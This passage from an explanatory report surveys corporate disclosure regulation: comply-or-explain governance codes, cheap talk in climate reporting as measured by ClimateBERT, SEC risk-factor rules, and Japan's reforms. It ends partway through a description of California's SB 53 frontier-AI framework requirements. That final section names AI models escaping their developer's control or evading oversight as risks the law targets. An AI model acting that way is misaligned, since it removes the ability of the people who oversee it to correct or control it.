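Pressure to comply can't be the whole explanation, though. Smaller German companies, many of which had a dominant family shareholder, probably faced less of it. They departed from their code more often, and for about a third of their departures they gave no reason and no plan to comply. A controlling family can find out why its own company has no audit committee without reading the annual report. Like large British companies, these companies lacked readers who would reward a good explanation, and I'd give that more weight than pressure.

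Copying probably contributes as well. Arcot and colleagues (2010) report that companies frequently used standard explanations, and Seidl and colleagues think that companies draw on similar companies' statements when wording their own, as lawyers do with contract terms. But neither study measured how much wording companies shared, and two boards could easily write "in the best interests of the company" without having read each other's reports. The clearest repetition in the British data comes from companies reusing their own explanations year after year.

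Some companies may also have had no reason they wanted to publish. If the manufacturer's founder remains both chair and chief executive because he refuses to give up either job, a specific explanation would embarrass him. Arcot and colleagues found only one company that stopped complying with a provision and gave a specific, verifiable reason that wasn't purely temporary. They suggest that good reasons to stop complying may be rare, or that managers who have them see no need to publish them.

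### The declaration on internal controls

A new version of the Code took effect for financial years starting on or after January 1, 2025, so companies began reporting under it in 2026. As of late August 2026, the latest listed edition of the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* was from November 2025 and covered reports under the previous Code.

The most demanding change, Provision 29, applies a year later. It calls for boards to declare whether the company's material controls (the ones that matter most for managing its risks) are effective. The first declarations are due in 2027. More than half of the companies in the FRC's 2025 sample mentioned the provision, and many described their preparations.

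Events can contradict a declaration that controls are effective much more easily than a claim that the founder should keep both jobs. If a board makes that declaration in March and discovers a large fraud in June, shareholders will want to know what it checked. A cautious board could test its controls more thoroughly, define "material" narrowly, or depart from the provision and explain why. Shareholders will be able to tell which it did only if the company identifies the controls it tested and any that failed.

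## Cheap talk and cherry-picking in climate-risk disclosures

Britain also chose comply-or-explain when it made listed companies report on climate change. Its rule refers to the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), a group of executives that an international body of financial regulators set up in 2015. The recommendations were voluntary in most countries until some governments made them compulsory, so researchers can compare how companies write about the same subjects with and without a mandate.

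### Four kinds of climate disclosure

The TCFD published 11 recommendations in 2017 under four headings. The examples below imagine what the manufacturer beside the river might write.

| Heading | What the company should describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who oversees climate risk | The audit committee discusses flooding twice a year. |
| Strategy | How climate change could affect the business | A flood like the one in 2024 would close the factory for six weeks. |
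| Risk management | How the company finds and handles climate risks | Managers include flooding in their annual risk review. |
| Metrics and targets | The figures it tracks and the goals it has set | We will cut the factory's emissions by 30 percent by 2030. |

The examples for governance and risk management only describe procedures, and a company can describe its procedures without calculating anything. Bingler, Kraus and Leippold explain that investors particularly need the other two categories to work out how much they could lose.

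France began requiring detailed climate reporting from large financial institutions in 2016. In December 2020, Britain's financial markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), introduced a rule requiring companies with a premium listing to state in their annual reports whether their disclosures were consistent with the TCFD's recommendations and, if not, to explain why. The rule affected 465 companies, excluding investment funds, according to *TCFD Reporting in the UK* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021).

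### Which topics companies left thin

Cherry-picking means disclosing the easy or favorable topics and omitting the rest. Bingler et al. (2022), in *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, looked for it in the annual reports of more than 800 companies that publicly supported the TCFD. They trained an early version of ClimateBERT, a language model for climate text, on more than 17,000 hand-labeled sentences about climate risk and over 300,000 ordinary sentences from annual reports. They then used the model to find climate disclosures and sort them under the TCFD's four headings. The reports covered six years, including some before 2017, so the researchers could compare disclosures from before and after the TCFD issued its recommendations.

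Disclosure increased by only about 1.9 percentage points between 2017 and 2020, mostly in governance and risk management. Outside the energy and utility industries, companies wrote particularly little about strategy or about metrics and targets. The researchers suspect that many supporters had just rearranged information they already published.

The TCFD's own review had found an increase of 6.0 points, but it measured whether each company made a given disclosure, while ClimateBERT measured how much companies disclosed. Adding one table of emissions would clearly improve a company's result in the TCFD's review but barely change its ClimateBERT result. Software that classifies sentences may also miss the table, and so understate how much companies disclose about metrics.

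Some companies may have put the missing material in separate sustainability reports. *CHATREPORT* (2023) describes software that scored 1,015 of these reports. Those from 2021 and 2022 conformed to the recommendations much more closely than those from 2016. The reports had grown to an average of 70 pages by 2021. However, according to the paper, a company can conform to the recommendations without being committed to its climate goals.

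Fear of liability could explain why companies neglected strategy and targets, since these sections contain most of the forecasts and promises, which may not come true. But these sections are also the hardest to write. A company that has never estimated its losses from flooding has nothing precise to publish, even if it doesn't fear liability.

### How software identifies a vague promise

To study promises more closely, the researchers needed a language model better suited to climate text. In *ClimateBert*, Webersinke, Kraus and colleagues (2021) took a small general-purpose model and trained it further on 2,046,523 paragraphs from climate news, summaries of scientific articles and the reports of more than 600 companies. Training the model to predict randomly hidden words in these paragraphs nearly halved its prediction error.

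They then trained ClimateBERT on particular tasks. For one, at least four experts labeled each of 1,220 paragraphs from company reports as related to climate or not. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best version of ClimateBERT scored 0.991 at reproducing those labels, compared with 0.986 for the original model. ClimateBERT was less reliable at interpreting passages about climate, scoring at best 0.838 at deciding whether a passage treated climate change as a risk, an opportunity or neither.

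Judging whether a promise is vague also requires interpretation. *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026), a paper on a newer model, defines a specific statement in the training data as one that contains a concrete commitment or a measurable target. By this definition, "We will cut the factory's emissions by 30 percent by 2030" is specific and "We are committed to a low-carbon future" isn't. According to the *Dataset Card for climate_specificity*, experts labeled all the data, which consist of 1,000 paragraphs for training and 320 for testing.

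### The cheap-talk index

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, used these labels to score companies. ClimateBERT first finds the paragraphs about climate, then selects those that describe a commitment or action, and finally sorts these into specific and non-specific. The score is

cheap-talk index = non-specific commitments ÷ all commitments.

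A company with ten commitments, four of them non-specific, scores 0.40. "Cheap talk" here just means vagueness.

The index doesn't measure whether companies keep their promises, and a company can improve its score by saying less. If the company with ten commitments deletes three of the vague ones, its score falls to 1 ÷ 7, or 0.14, although readers have learned nothing new. If it deletes all ten, it has no score, because the formula would divide by zero. It could also lower its score by attaching a number to a trivially easy promise. Bingler and colleagues rejected simple keyword searches partly because research shows that companies adjust their wording when they expect software to read it, and companies could learn to write for ClimateBERT too.

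Models can also mislabel general discussion as a commitment. *ESGPT* (2026) describes a company that quoted a United Nations report on what the world must do to limit warming to 1.5°C. All five models compared, including GPT-5.1, labeled the passage as a climate commitment or action by the company. One example doesn't show how often this happens. But if ClimateBERT makes the same mistake, it will tend to overstate cheap talk, because general passages about the climate rarely contain a company's own targets.

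### What the index found

The researchers scored 14,584 annual reports from the 1,543 companies in the MSCI World Index, which covers large and medium-sized companies in developed countries. In a summary for investors, Bingler and colleagues reported that climate commitments increased by nearly 20 percent between 2010 and 2020, while cheap talk increased by almost 80 percent. Among financial companies, commitments rose by more than 150 percent and cheap talk by more than 60 percent.

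These figures could mean that companies made either fewer or more specific commitments, depending on what share was vague in 2010. If 25 of every 100 commitments were vague that year, an 80 percent rise in the index and a 20 percent rise in commitments would produce 54 vague commitments out of 120, so specific ones would have fallen from 75 to 66. If only ten of every 100 were vague, specific commitments would have risen from 90 to about 98.

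Bingler and colleagues also tested whether three kinds of involvement in climate initiatives were associated with less cheap talk: publicly supporting the TCFD, having the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) check the company's emissions targets, and being targeted by Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that pressures major emitters. The table gives the estimated difference in the cheap talk index for each, with the coefficients converted to percentage points.

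| | 2010–2020 | 2010–2020, adjusted for companies' finances | 2017–2020, adjusted for companies' finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCFD support | +3.5 | +3.9 | +2.5 |
| Science-based target | −0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Climate Action 100+ target | −6.3 | −3.6 | −4.1 |

TCFD supporters made three or four more vague commitments in every hundred than other companies did, though the estimate for 2017–2020 is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. None of the estimates for science-based targets is significant. The researchers wrote in their summary for investors that these targets seem to reduce cheap talk slightly after a year, but the estimated reduction is 0.3 points and could easily be due to chance.

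Pressure from investors looks more promising. But the researchers compared companies' reports with those of others in the same country and others in the same industry and year, not with the companies' own earlier reports. Climate Action 100+ chose which companies to target based on their emissions, and large emitters may already have had detailed plans. Similarly, a company that supports the TCFD may write more about climate, including more vague promises.

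The link between cheap talk and emissions depends on the period. For 2010–2020, the researchers found no significant relationship. For 2017–2020, companies with vaguer disclosures had faster growth in total emissions, which include those of their suppliers and customers. The coefficient was 0.32, so if the researchers measured growth as a proportion, a company whose index was ten points higher had emissions growth about 3.2 percentage points faster. For emissions from companies' own operations and the energy they bought, the relationship was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. The result for total emissions was stronger but relies on less reliable data, because emissions by suppliers and customers are harder to measure and the data included estimates as well as company-reported figures.

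Companies with more negative news coverage about the environment also had more cheap talk. The researchers suggest these companies might use vague promises to repair their reputations. More cheap talk was also associated with more controversies the following year, though only weakly over the full period. Both results could arise if badly managed companies tend to pollute more and plan less.

### What mandates changed

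In 2022, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold thought compulsory reporting might solve the cherry-picking problem. They pointed to France, where companies disclosed much more overall by 2020 and gave more prominence to strategy, metrics and targets. But a comparison with one country can't show how much of this was due to its law. The later summary of the cheap-talk index was more pessimistic, arguing that the TCFD's recommendations, even if compulsory, would not produce accurate enough information without more regulation, standardization and guidance.

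British reports for the first compulsory year fit that view fairly well. The FRC reviewed 25 companies and called the results "a significant step forwards". The FCA's separate review included figures for 171 companies and a closer reading of 31. Board Agenda's *FCA and FRC review TCFD disclosures by listed companies* (2022) reported that many companies' disclosures still lacked specificity or metrics. The FRC's sample may even have been better than average. Travers Smith's *Mandatory TCFD disclosures scrutinised for the first time* notes that it focused on larger companies in industries with a high climate impact, which regulators expected to be further ahead.

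Evidence from New Zealand is more favorable. *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose* (Gehricke, Leippold et al., 2025) combined a survey with a language model that measured how fully companies complied with the country's compulsory standards. It concluded that the mandate significantly increased the quantity of reporting, and the quality seems to have improved too. However, greater compliance partly reflects broader coverage rather than greater precision. The country's standard-setter, the XRB, also found that the rules affected companies outside the mandate, because reporting companies asked their suppliers and other business partners for emissions figures. This is probably good for disclosure, but it makes companies outside the mandate a poor comparison group.

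Evidence on the European Union's wider reporting directive is still limited because the first reports under it covered the 2024 financial year. According to Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026), earlier European research found that the effects of disclosure mandates varied between companies and industries.

Where a company discloses something may matter as much as whether the law requires the disclosure. *Climate disclosure in financial statements* found that climate disclosures in audited accounts matched companies' exposure to climate change better than the largely voluntary and unenforced disclosures elsewhere. The audited disclosures also seemed to displace cheap talk. An auditor who asks why a factory's value hasn't fallen after two floods needs a figure or a reason from the company. But accounts cover only the risks that affect the numbers in them, so auditing wouldn't help much with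 a pledge about the distant future.

Investors do respond to some details. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Climate-Related Financial Impact Disclosures Relevant to Equity Markets?* (2025) describes a study of the financial effects that companies expected from climate change. Companies had lower market values when they reported imminent risks, especially physical ones such as flooding, or likely losses from new climate policies and the shift to cleaner energy. Investors seemed to ignore almost everything else. A rule that requires companies to say when a risk might occur and how likely it is could therefore be more useful than one that requires only a description, such as the SEC's risk-factor rule.

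### Governments scale back

Several governments have since reduced or delayed their requirements. The SEC adopted a climate-disclosure rule in March 2024 but suspended it the next month, after companies and states sued. In March 2025 it stopped defending the rule in court. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit the reporting directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and annual revenue above €450 million, which would exempt most of the companies it was originally meant to cover.

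In 2023 California passed two climate-disclosure laws for companies that do business in the state. SB 253 requires those with revenue above $1 billion to report their emissions, and SB 261 requires those above $500 million to report their climate-related financial risks. Business groups sued, arguing that the laws unconstitutionally compelled speech. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked enforcement of SB 261 while it considered their appeal but left SB 253 in force.

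Britain has moved in the other direction. The FCA's *CP26/5*, a 2026 consultation, proposed replacing the TCFD-based rule with compulsory climate reporting under new UK standards. Companies could still omit emissions by suppliers and customers, and subjects other than climate, if they explained why. The government is separately reviewing the climate rules in company law, and Linklaters, in its *ESG quick guide UK climate disclosure rules under Listing Rules*, expects that review to finish by spring 2027.

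### Greenwashing suits and silence

Companies that make climate promises can also be sued for greenwashing, which means exaggerating their environmental record or plans. In March 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that the airline KLM had misled consumers in its advertising, partly through vague and general claims about environmental benefits. In October 2025 a Paris court ruled against the oil company TotalEnergies over statements about reaching carbon neutrality by 2050 and its role in the energy transition. Both cases concerned consumer law, and they suggest that it protects vague or distant promises less than American securities law protected Cigna's statements about compliance.

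A company required to support its claims with evidence can respond with better evidence, a narrower promise or silence. Canada provides the clearest example of silence. In June 2024, Bill C-59 amended its competition law to require companies to have adequate evidence, gathered by an internationally recognized method, for claims about the environmental benefits of their business activities. The Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil sands companies, promptly removed nearly all the content from its website and blamed uncertainty about the law.

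In a briefing on compulsory sustainability reporting, the Smith School of Business concludes that the bill weakened companies' incentives to disclose voluntarily. The Pathways case supports this, but the companies may have been unable to substantiate some of the deleted claims, and removing those would be a success for the law. Researchers would need to compare each deleted claim with the company's evidence to identify the unsupported ones. The cheap-talk index wouldn't help, since companies that stop making commitments drop out of it.

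The law probably had a stronger effect on voluntary disclosure because Canada had no general disclosure mandate to counteract it. Canada's sustainability reporting standards remained voluntary, and in April 2025 its securities regulators paused their plan to require climate disclosures. Environmental claims now carried more legal risk for Canadian companies, but many could avoid that risk by saying nothing.

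## What regulators have tried against boilerplate, and what it did

Canada's law gave companies a reason to delete environmental claims they couldn't support. Regulators who want companies to keep disclosing, but more usefully, have mostly used other tools, such as style rules, staff letters, summaries and standard forms. As early as 1964, the SEC advised companies selling speculative securities to describe the main risks in "short, concise paragraphs", as quoted by Corporate Compliance Insights. Risk sections have grown far longer since then.

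### Plain English

The SEC's plain-English rule, which took effect in October 1998, applies to the parts of a prospectus that investors are most likely to read: the cover page, the summary and the risk factors. In those parts, companies must use short sentences, everyday words and the active voice, and avoid legal jargon and multiple negatives. The SEC encouraged the same style in annual reports, and in 2005 it required plain English in the reports' new risk sections.

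Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, the critics of the Fog index, studied the effect of the 1998 rule in *Regulation and Financial Disclosure* (2014). They scored filings on features the SEC had told companies to use or avoid, such as sentence length, passive verbs, legal jargon and personal pronouns. Filings became plainer on these measures after the rule, especially the prospectuses it covered. SEC staff normally review the prospectus for an initial public offering before the company can sell any shares, so they can delay a badly written one. They review annual reports only after publication, which may be why those improved less.

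The improvement doesn't seem to have lasted. Dyer and colleagues found that annual reports became less readable between 1996 and 2013 as they grew longer. The 2005 mandate did little to make high-risk companies' warnings more readable in Nelson and Pritchard's sample, and privacy policies still had very long sentences after the GDPR required plain language.

Plain English wouldn't get rid of boilerplate even if every company used it. "Floods could hurt our business" has short words, an active verb and no jargon, but almost any company could write it. *The effect of boilerplate language on nonprofessional investors' judgments* (Arikan, 2021) found in an experiment that ordinary investors who read a generic risk disclosure reacted less strongly than those who read a specific one.

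### Letters from SEC staff

SEC staff must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. If they find a risk section too thin or too general, they write to the company, which normally has ten business days to reply. The company can defend its text, amend the filing or promise to change the next one. The staff publish the correspondence after the review ends, so competitors and their lawyers can read it.

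Boilerplate is a poor answer to one of these letters, because the staff have read the company's text and asked about a particular gap. If they ask the manufacturer beside the river how often its factory has flooded, it can hardly reply that natural disasters may disrupt its operations. In the earlier model, the letters raise q, the chance that a regulator finds a vague text inadequate. The penalty is usually only the work of replying, although Credit Suisse's investors later used one of these letters in their lawsuit.

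Few annual reports lead to a comment letter from SEC staff about risk factors. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) found in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* that companies that received no letter changed their risk sections more the following year if the staff had commented on the risk section of the industry leader, a close rival or many companies in the industry. These companies also added more information specific to themselves.

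This is some of the best evidence that a regulator can make risk sections more specific, and it means a small staff can influence many companies. It isn't conclusive, because a sudden problem in an industry could prompt the regulator to send letters and also give every company in that industry something new to write about.

Letters probably also make risk sections longer, because the staff ask companies to add risks far more often than to remove them. The letters may also encourage imitation, since Cazier and colleagues found that companies with wording typical of their industry received slightly fewer of them. A company that wants to avoid a letter can publish the details that the staff requested from its rival, or it can use the industry's typical wording.

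### Summaries and headings

In 2020 the SEC tried to change the structure of risk sections. Its amendments to Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the rule on risk factors, made three main changes:

- Companies must disclose "material" risks, where the old rule had asked for the "most significant" ones.
- If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.
- Companies must group risks under relevant headings. The SEC discourages risks that could apply to any company, but a company that includes them must put them at the end under "General Risk Factors".

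The SEC hoped that companies would shorten their sections to avoid writing a summary, and that a separate heading would make generic risks easier to skip. *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*, by Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, reports what happened at 434 S&P 500 companies. Deloitte and the University of Southern California, where the three work, have tracked these sections since the amendments took effect in November 2020.

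| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pages | 12.2 | 13.3 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 13.7 |
| Average number of risk factors | Just under 31 | Just over 31 | Just under 31.4 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Companies with a summary | n/a | 22% | 23% | 24% | 24% |
| Companies with a general-risks heading | n/a | 142 | 140 | 140 | 136 |

The sections grew by about 12 percent, although the number of risks hardly changed. If the page counts include the summaries, the rule caused some of this growth. About 24 percent of companies had summaries, which averaged 1.5 pages. These would add 0.36 pages to the overall average, or roughly a quarter of the increase.

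These counts have no comparison group, so the sections might have grown even more without the amendments. The amendments also came during the pandemic, and Kingsley and colleagues attribute some of the growth in the first two years to new risk factors about COVID-19 and climate change. Still, nothing in the counts suggests that the 15-page threshold made large companies write less overall. A company with 16 pages of warnings could avoid writing the summary by cutting one page, but a company with 30 pages would have to cut half of them to avoid writing a page and a half.

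The headings did little to organize the material. Companies used five on average, often with broad names such as "business" or "operations", and 80 companies put between 20 and 54 risks under a single heading. Nearly a third of companies used the general-risks heading, usually for about five risks, including natural disasters, litigation and the loss of key staff. Kingsley and colleagues say this goes against the SEC's advice, but these companies were at least labeling their generic risks. Some of the others may have put similar warnings under other headings. Investors learn no more from a paragraph about key staff when it moves to a different part of the document.

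The SEC has also considered requiring companies to rank their risks by importance. *Voluntary Disclosure Through the Prominence of Risk Factors in the 10-K* (Chin, Liu and Moffitt, 2026) found that the order companies choose voluntarily is already informative. A ranking rule might make it less informative if lawyers worried about getting the ranking wrong and settled on a standard order.

The summaries might help readers even if they don't shorten anything. Durney, Smith and Wynes (2021) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by giving retail investors a modified annual report. According to a summary of the published version, the 100 participants spent about 19.5 minutes on the report, and an SEC-style summary did not significantly change how risky they thought the company was. The p-value was 0.456, so a difference at least this large would appear about 46 percent of the time if summaries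 had no effect.

The researchers also tested linking each risk to the financial statement lines it could affect. Participants who saw the links rated the company as riskier when that was appropriate (p = 0.007). A separate test on 92 professional investors found no significant effect, perhaps because professionals already make these connections. With only 100 retail investors, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the summary, and a summary could save readers time without changing their opinion. Still, investors seem to have needed help connecting the risks to the accounts more than they needed a shorter list.

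### A standard form for financial privacy notices

A regulator can also write most of the disclosure itself. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires American banks and other financial companies to tell customers how they share personal information. The original rules included sample clauses, and a company that used them where they applied met the law's content requirements. This encouraged boilerplate, and the resulting notices were hard to understand.

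In 2009 eight federal agencies replaced the clauses with a model form. Its main feature is a table of seven reasons for sharing customers' information, such as the company's own marketing or marketing by unrelated companies. For each reason, the company states whether it shares and whether customers can limit the sharing. The form is optional, but a company that uses it properly has a safe harbor from claims that its notice lacks the required content. Before the agencies adopted the form, Alan Levy and Manoj Hastak tested several designs for the agencies and found that consumers understood a notice with a table better than the existing kind.

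*A Large-Scale Evaluation of U.S. Financial Institutions' Standardized Privacy Notices* (Cranor, Leon and Ur, 2016) used software to collect and analyze 6,191 notices. It found large differences in companies' stated practices, even among companies of the same type. Large institutions shared information more than small ones did. Thousands of institutions shared at least some information without letting customers opt out, which the law permits for some purposes.

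The software also found notices that contradicted themselves and companies that apparently denied customers a choice the law required. If a bank writes that it shares information with unrelated companies for their marketing and that customers can't limit this, the form is evidence of a violation. With an ordinary privacy policy, a regulator might have to interpret several pages of vague wording, such as "may" and "as necessary", to reach the same conclusion.

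By the measures in the earlier sections, these notices would be almost entirely boilerplate, because nearly every sentence is the same. But readers know which parts are standard, so they can go straight to the answers. They can learn more from a yes or no in a fixed place than from a paragraph in the company's own words.

The form works because its questions have short answers that the agencies could predict. But it doesn't identify the companies that receive a customer's information, and "everyday business purposes", one of its standard reasons for sharing, covers a great deal. Cranor and colleagues also studied what companies stated, not what they did. A form can make it easier to prove that an answer is false, but only after somebody investigates.

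### Japan's request for specific content

Before 2019, critics of Japanese risk sections complained that companies wrote generic text, repeated it every year and didn't connect it to their strategies. Japan's Financial Services Agency responded with a more demanding rule that asked companies to describe how likely each main risk was, when it might occur, how it would affect their results and what they were doing about it. The agency also published examples of good disclosure but left the format and wording to companies, an approach regulators call principles-based.

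Aikawa and Yoshida compared the risk sections of 1,977 listed companies before and after the reform. They left out the 2019 financial year, when companies were making one-time adjustments. The lengths below are converted from the logarithms they reported.

| Average or typical value | 2015–2018 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | About 2,100 | About 3,400 |
| Specificity (named-entity words per 1,000 content words) | 55 | 49 |
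| Readability (higher is easier) | 7.95 | 7.77 |
| Boilerplate | 32.9% | 32.8% |
| Stickiness (from 2016) | 0.957 | 0.922 |
| Relevance (similarity to the company's strategy section) | 0.213 | 0.268 |

The typical section became more than 60 percent longer, with the largest increases among companies that had written very little. Companies also rewrote more of their text each year. The amount of editing, measured as one minus the stickiness score, nearly doubled from 0.043 to 0.078. But the sections became harder to read and slightly less specific, and the share of boilerplate barely changed.

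Readers may still have received more facts. On these averages, specificity fell by about 11 percent while length rose by about 63 percent, so the typical section probably contained around 45 percent more named details in total. But readers had to read much more text to find them.

Padding doesn't fully explain the fall in specificity, since companies that added more text tended to do slightly better on this measure than those that added less. Specificity fell most among the companies that had been most specific. Some of them may have started with very short sections, in which a few names and dates were enough for a high score.

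The measure may also miss some of what the regulators wanted. If a company writes that a risk is "moderately likely" and that it has found a second supplier, it has answered two of the agency's questions without naming a date, place or amount. Someone would have to read the sections to find out how often companies did this.

The rise in relevance may also exaggerate the improvement. Aikawa and Yoshida measure relevance by comparing the vocabulary of the risk and strategy sections, and longer texts are more likely to share words. Companies that added more text did tend to show larger increases in relevance. Aikawa and Yoshida suggest that some of the new text linked risks to strategy, which is plausible, but part of the increase could come from length alone.

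The study has no comparison group, and nearly all of the later period overlaps with the pandemic or its aftermath. However, length rose and stickiness fell sharply in reports for 2019, so the reform is a likely cause of those changes. Reports from the largest companies, listed on the Tokyo exchange's Prime market, changed most. Reports from companies on its Growth market hardly changed, except that they became less specific, though the sample included only 51 of these companies.

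Companies therefore updated their risk sections more often but didn't write noticeably more specifically. The GDPR's list of required topics similarly added more coverage than precision.

### Atkins's two ideas

The SEC's current chairman, Atkins, doesn't think the 2020 amendments worked. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he said that some companies may have cut their risk factor sections to under 15 pages, but many more kept a long section and put a summary on top. He called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" and suggested two ways to shorten them, depending on whether their main purpose is to inform investors or to defend companies in court.

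To inform investors better, the SEC or each company could publish a separate list of risks that affect most businesses, such as new legislation, geopolitical conflict and natural disasters. Companies would refer to the list in their annual reports and write only about risks specific to them. Atkins compared the list to the "general terms and conditions" of investing.

If risk factors are mainly a legal defense, he suggested, a safe harbor could protect companies that leave out the generic ones. Failing to disclose the effects of publicized events that were reasonably likely to affect most companies would then not be a material omission. The protection could apply to some or all of the federal antifraud rules.

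Companies generally favored more legal protection. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) summarizes comments that companies and investors sent to the SEC. The US Chamber of Commerce supported a safe harbor for events that affect most companies. Jasmine Wang, who teaches commerce at the University of Virginia, said changes to disclosure and litigation had to "go hand-in-hand", because otherwise companies would still have a reason to write long sections. Nasdaq wanted the SEC to state that risk factors concern only the future, which would help companies in Funko's position. The law firm Jones Day proposed treating risk factors as management's opinions, so that investors would have to prove that managers didn't believe them or had left out facts.

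Investors were much less enthusiastic, even when they disliked boilerplate. The California pension fund CalPERS agreed that text written out of fear of lawsuits doesn't serve investors, but it opposed replacing company-specific disclosure with a shared list. The New York City Comptroller's Office defended lawsuits, arguing that "liability drives reliability". MassPRIM, a Massachusetts pension manager, warned that a company's risks are hard to understand when the information is scattered across several places.

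The best objection came from Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. It argued that when a risk is common, investors most need to know how exposed a particular company is and what it plans to do. Natural disasters belong on any shared list, but a flood could shut a manufacturer's only factory, and investors won't learn that if the company just refers to the list. Atkins does expect companies to add their own risks, but their lawyers would have to decide when a common risk had become specific enough to disclose separately.

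The same difficulty affects the safe harbor. Foley & Lardner points out that courts would have to decide what is reasonably likely to affect most companies, and that different courts might disagree. A war may affect nearly every company's energy costs but threaten the survival of only a few. A safe harbor that covered all of them equally would protect companies that stay silent in the cases where disclosure is most useful.

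It is also unclear how many warnings companies would delete under the safe harbor. Since the *Macquarie* decision, investors can't use the SEC's general antifraud rule to sue over a pure omission from an annual report. The safe harbor would matter more for registration statements, where liability for omissions is stricter, and for omissions that make another statement misleading.

Companies also keep generic warnings because the warnings may help defend a forecast in court. Suppose the manufacturer deletes its paragraph about pandemics, predicts revenue of $50 million and then misses the target because of a pandemic. The safe harbor would protect the company from liability for the deletion, but the company would have lost a warning that might have helped get a lawsuit over the forecast dismissed. Its lawyer could reasonably advise keeping the paragraph. Referring to a shared list instead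 might not be enough, since courts often look for warnings tailored to the company. Many companies probably wouldn't rely on the list until the SEC settled whether it counted as a meaningful warning.

### What the SEC has proposed since

The SEC doesn't appear to have proposed a rule on risk factors by late November 2026. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) listed a proposal on the agency's agenda, "Rationalization of Disclosure Practices", which was due in October and was probably the wider reform of Regulation S-K. But on November 23, A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) said the review of that regulation was still in progress and the agency had yet to propose meaningful litigation reform.

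The SEC (2026) did publish a proposal on November 13 about disclosing the pay of executives and directors. Companies would usually have to report the pay of two executives, instead of five or more. The proposal would also replace a list of 15 example topics for the accompanying discussion with three that companies must address. The SEC calls this more principles-based. Japan's experience suggests that such an approach may not reduce boilerplate much, although the SEC is trying to cut immaterial detail, while Japan's regulators wanted companies to add useful detail.

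Atkins has become more cautious about what a rule can achieve. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, he said in July that the SEC had received more than 100 comment letters on reforming Regulation S-K, some of which recommended letting companies omit any required item that wasn't material to them. He thought this could help, but only if companies used the freedom. He had heard that some were reluctant to delete old text, or included a disclosure just because a competitor had it, and he warned of a "disclosure death spiral". Nelson and Pritchard found the same habit in companies that kept their warnings after their litigation risk fell.

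### Which tools changed the text

| Tool | Length | Specificity | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 plain-English rule | No lasting reduction | Style improved, but researchers did not test specificity | Strongest in prospectuses |
| SEC staff letters | Probably increased | Increased, including at companies that received no letter | May also encourage wording typical of the industry |
| 2020 summary and headings | Increased by about 12% in four years | No direct measurement | Added summaries and grouped some generic risks at the end |
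| Model financial privacy form | Limited by the form | Clear answers to seven questions, with little detail | Made notices easy to compare and some violations visible |
| GDPR content list | Increased | Slightly more policies gained than lost | Brought neglected topics into policies |
| Japan's 2019 reform | Increased by about 63% | Fell slightly | Companies updated their text more each year |

The 2020 amendments come closest to only rearranging text. A company could comply by adding a page and a half at the front and moving five paragraphs to the back, without learning anything new about its risks. Of the tools in the table, only the form, which leaves companies little room to write, has good evidence of making texts shorter. A page limit, which some companies suggested to the SEC, would also shorten them, but companies might meet it by deleting the details and keeping the general warnings.

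Staff letters and the privacy form did best at getting definite information from companies. In both cases, a regulator asks a question that a general statement doesn't answer, and can easily see whether the company has answered it. Style rules and broad requests for specific text let the company decide what is specific enough. However, staff need to know enough about a business to ask good questions in their letters, and the designers of a form have to choose their questions in advance.

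The form could also be a better model for a safe harbor than Atkins's proposal. A bank gets its protection by answering seven questions, whereas Atkins would protect companies that left generic risks out. If the SEC instead protected companies that published their own exposure to each common risk, it would partly meet Norges Bank's objection and give the manufacturer's lawyer a reason to mention the river.

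## What frontier AI framework laws require and who enforces them

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, gives AI developers ten topics to address in their own words. By comparison, a bank that uses the federal privacy form answers seven fixed questions. New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53, while the European Union gives a regulator more say over what a framework contains.

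### Who needs a framework in California

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any training after the first run. A developer must write a framework only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, written after Illinois passed its law in July 2026, reports that only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold. It cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

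The framework deals only with catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice falls outside this definition, however much harm it does in total.

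### The ten topics

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, the framework must describe how the developer approaches:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards based on those tests
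- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outsiders to assess the risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
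- managing the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight

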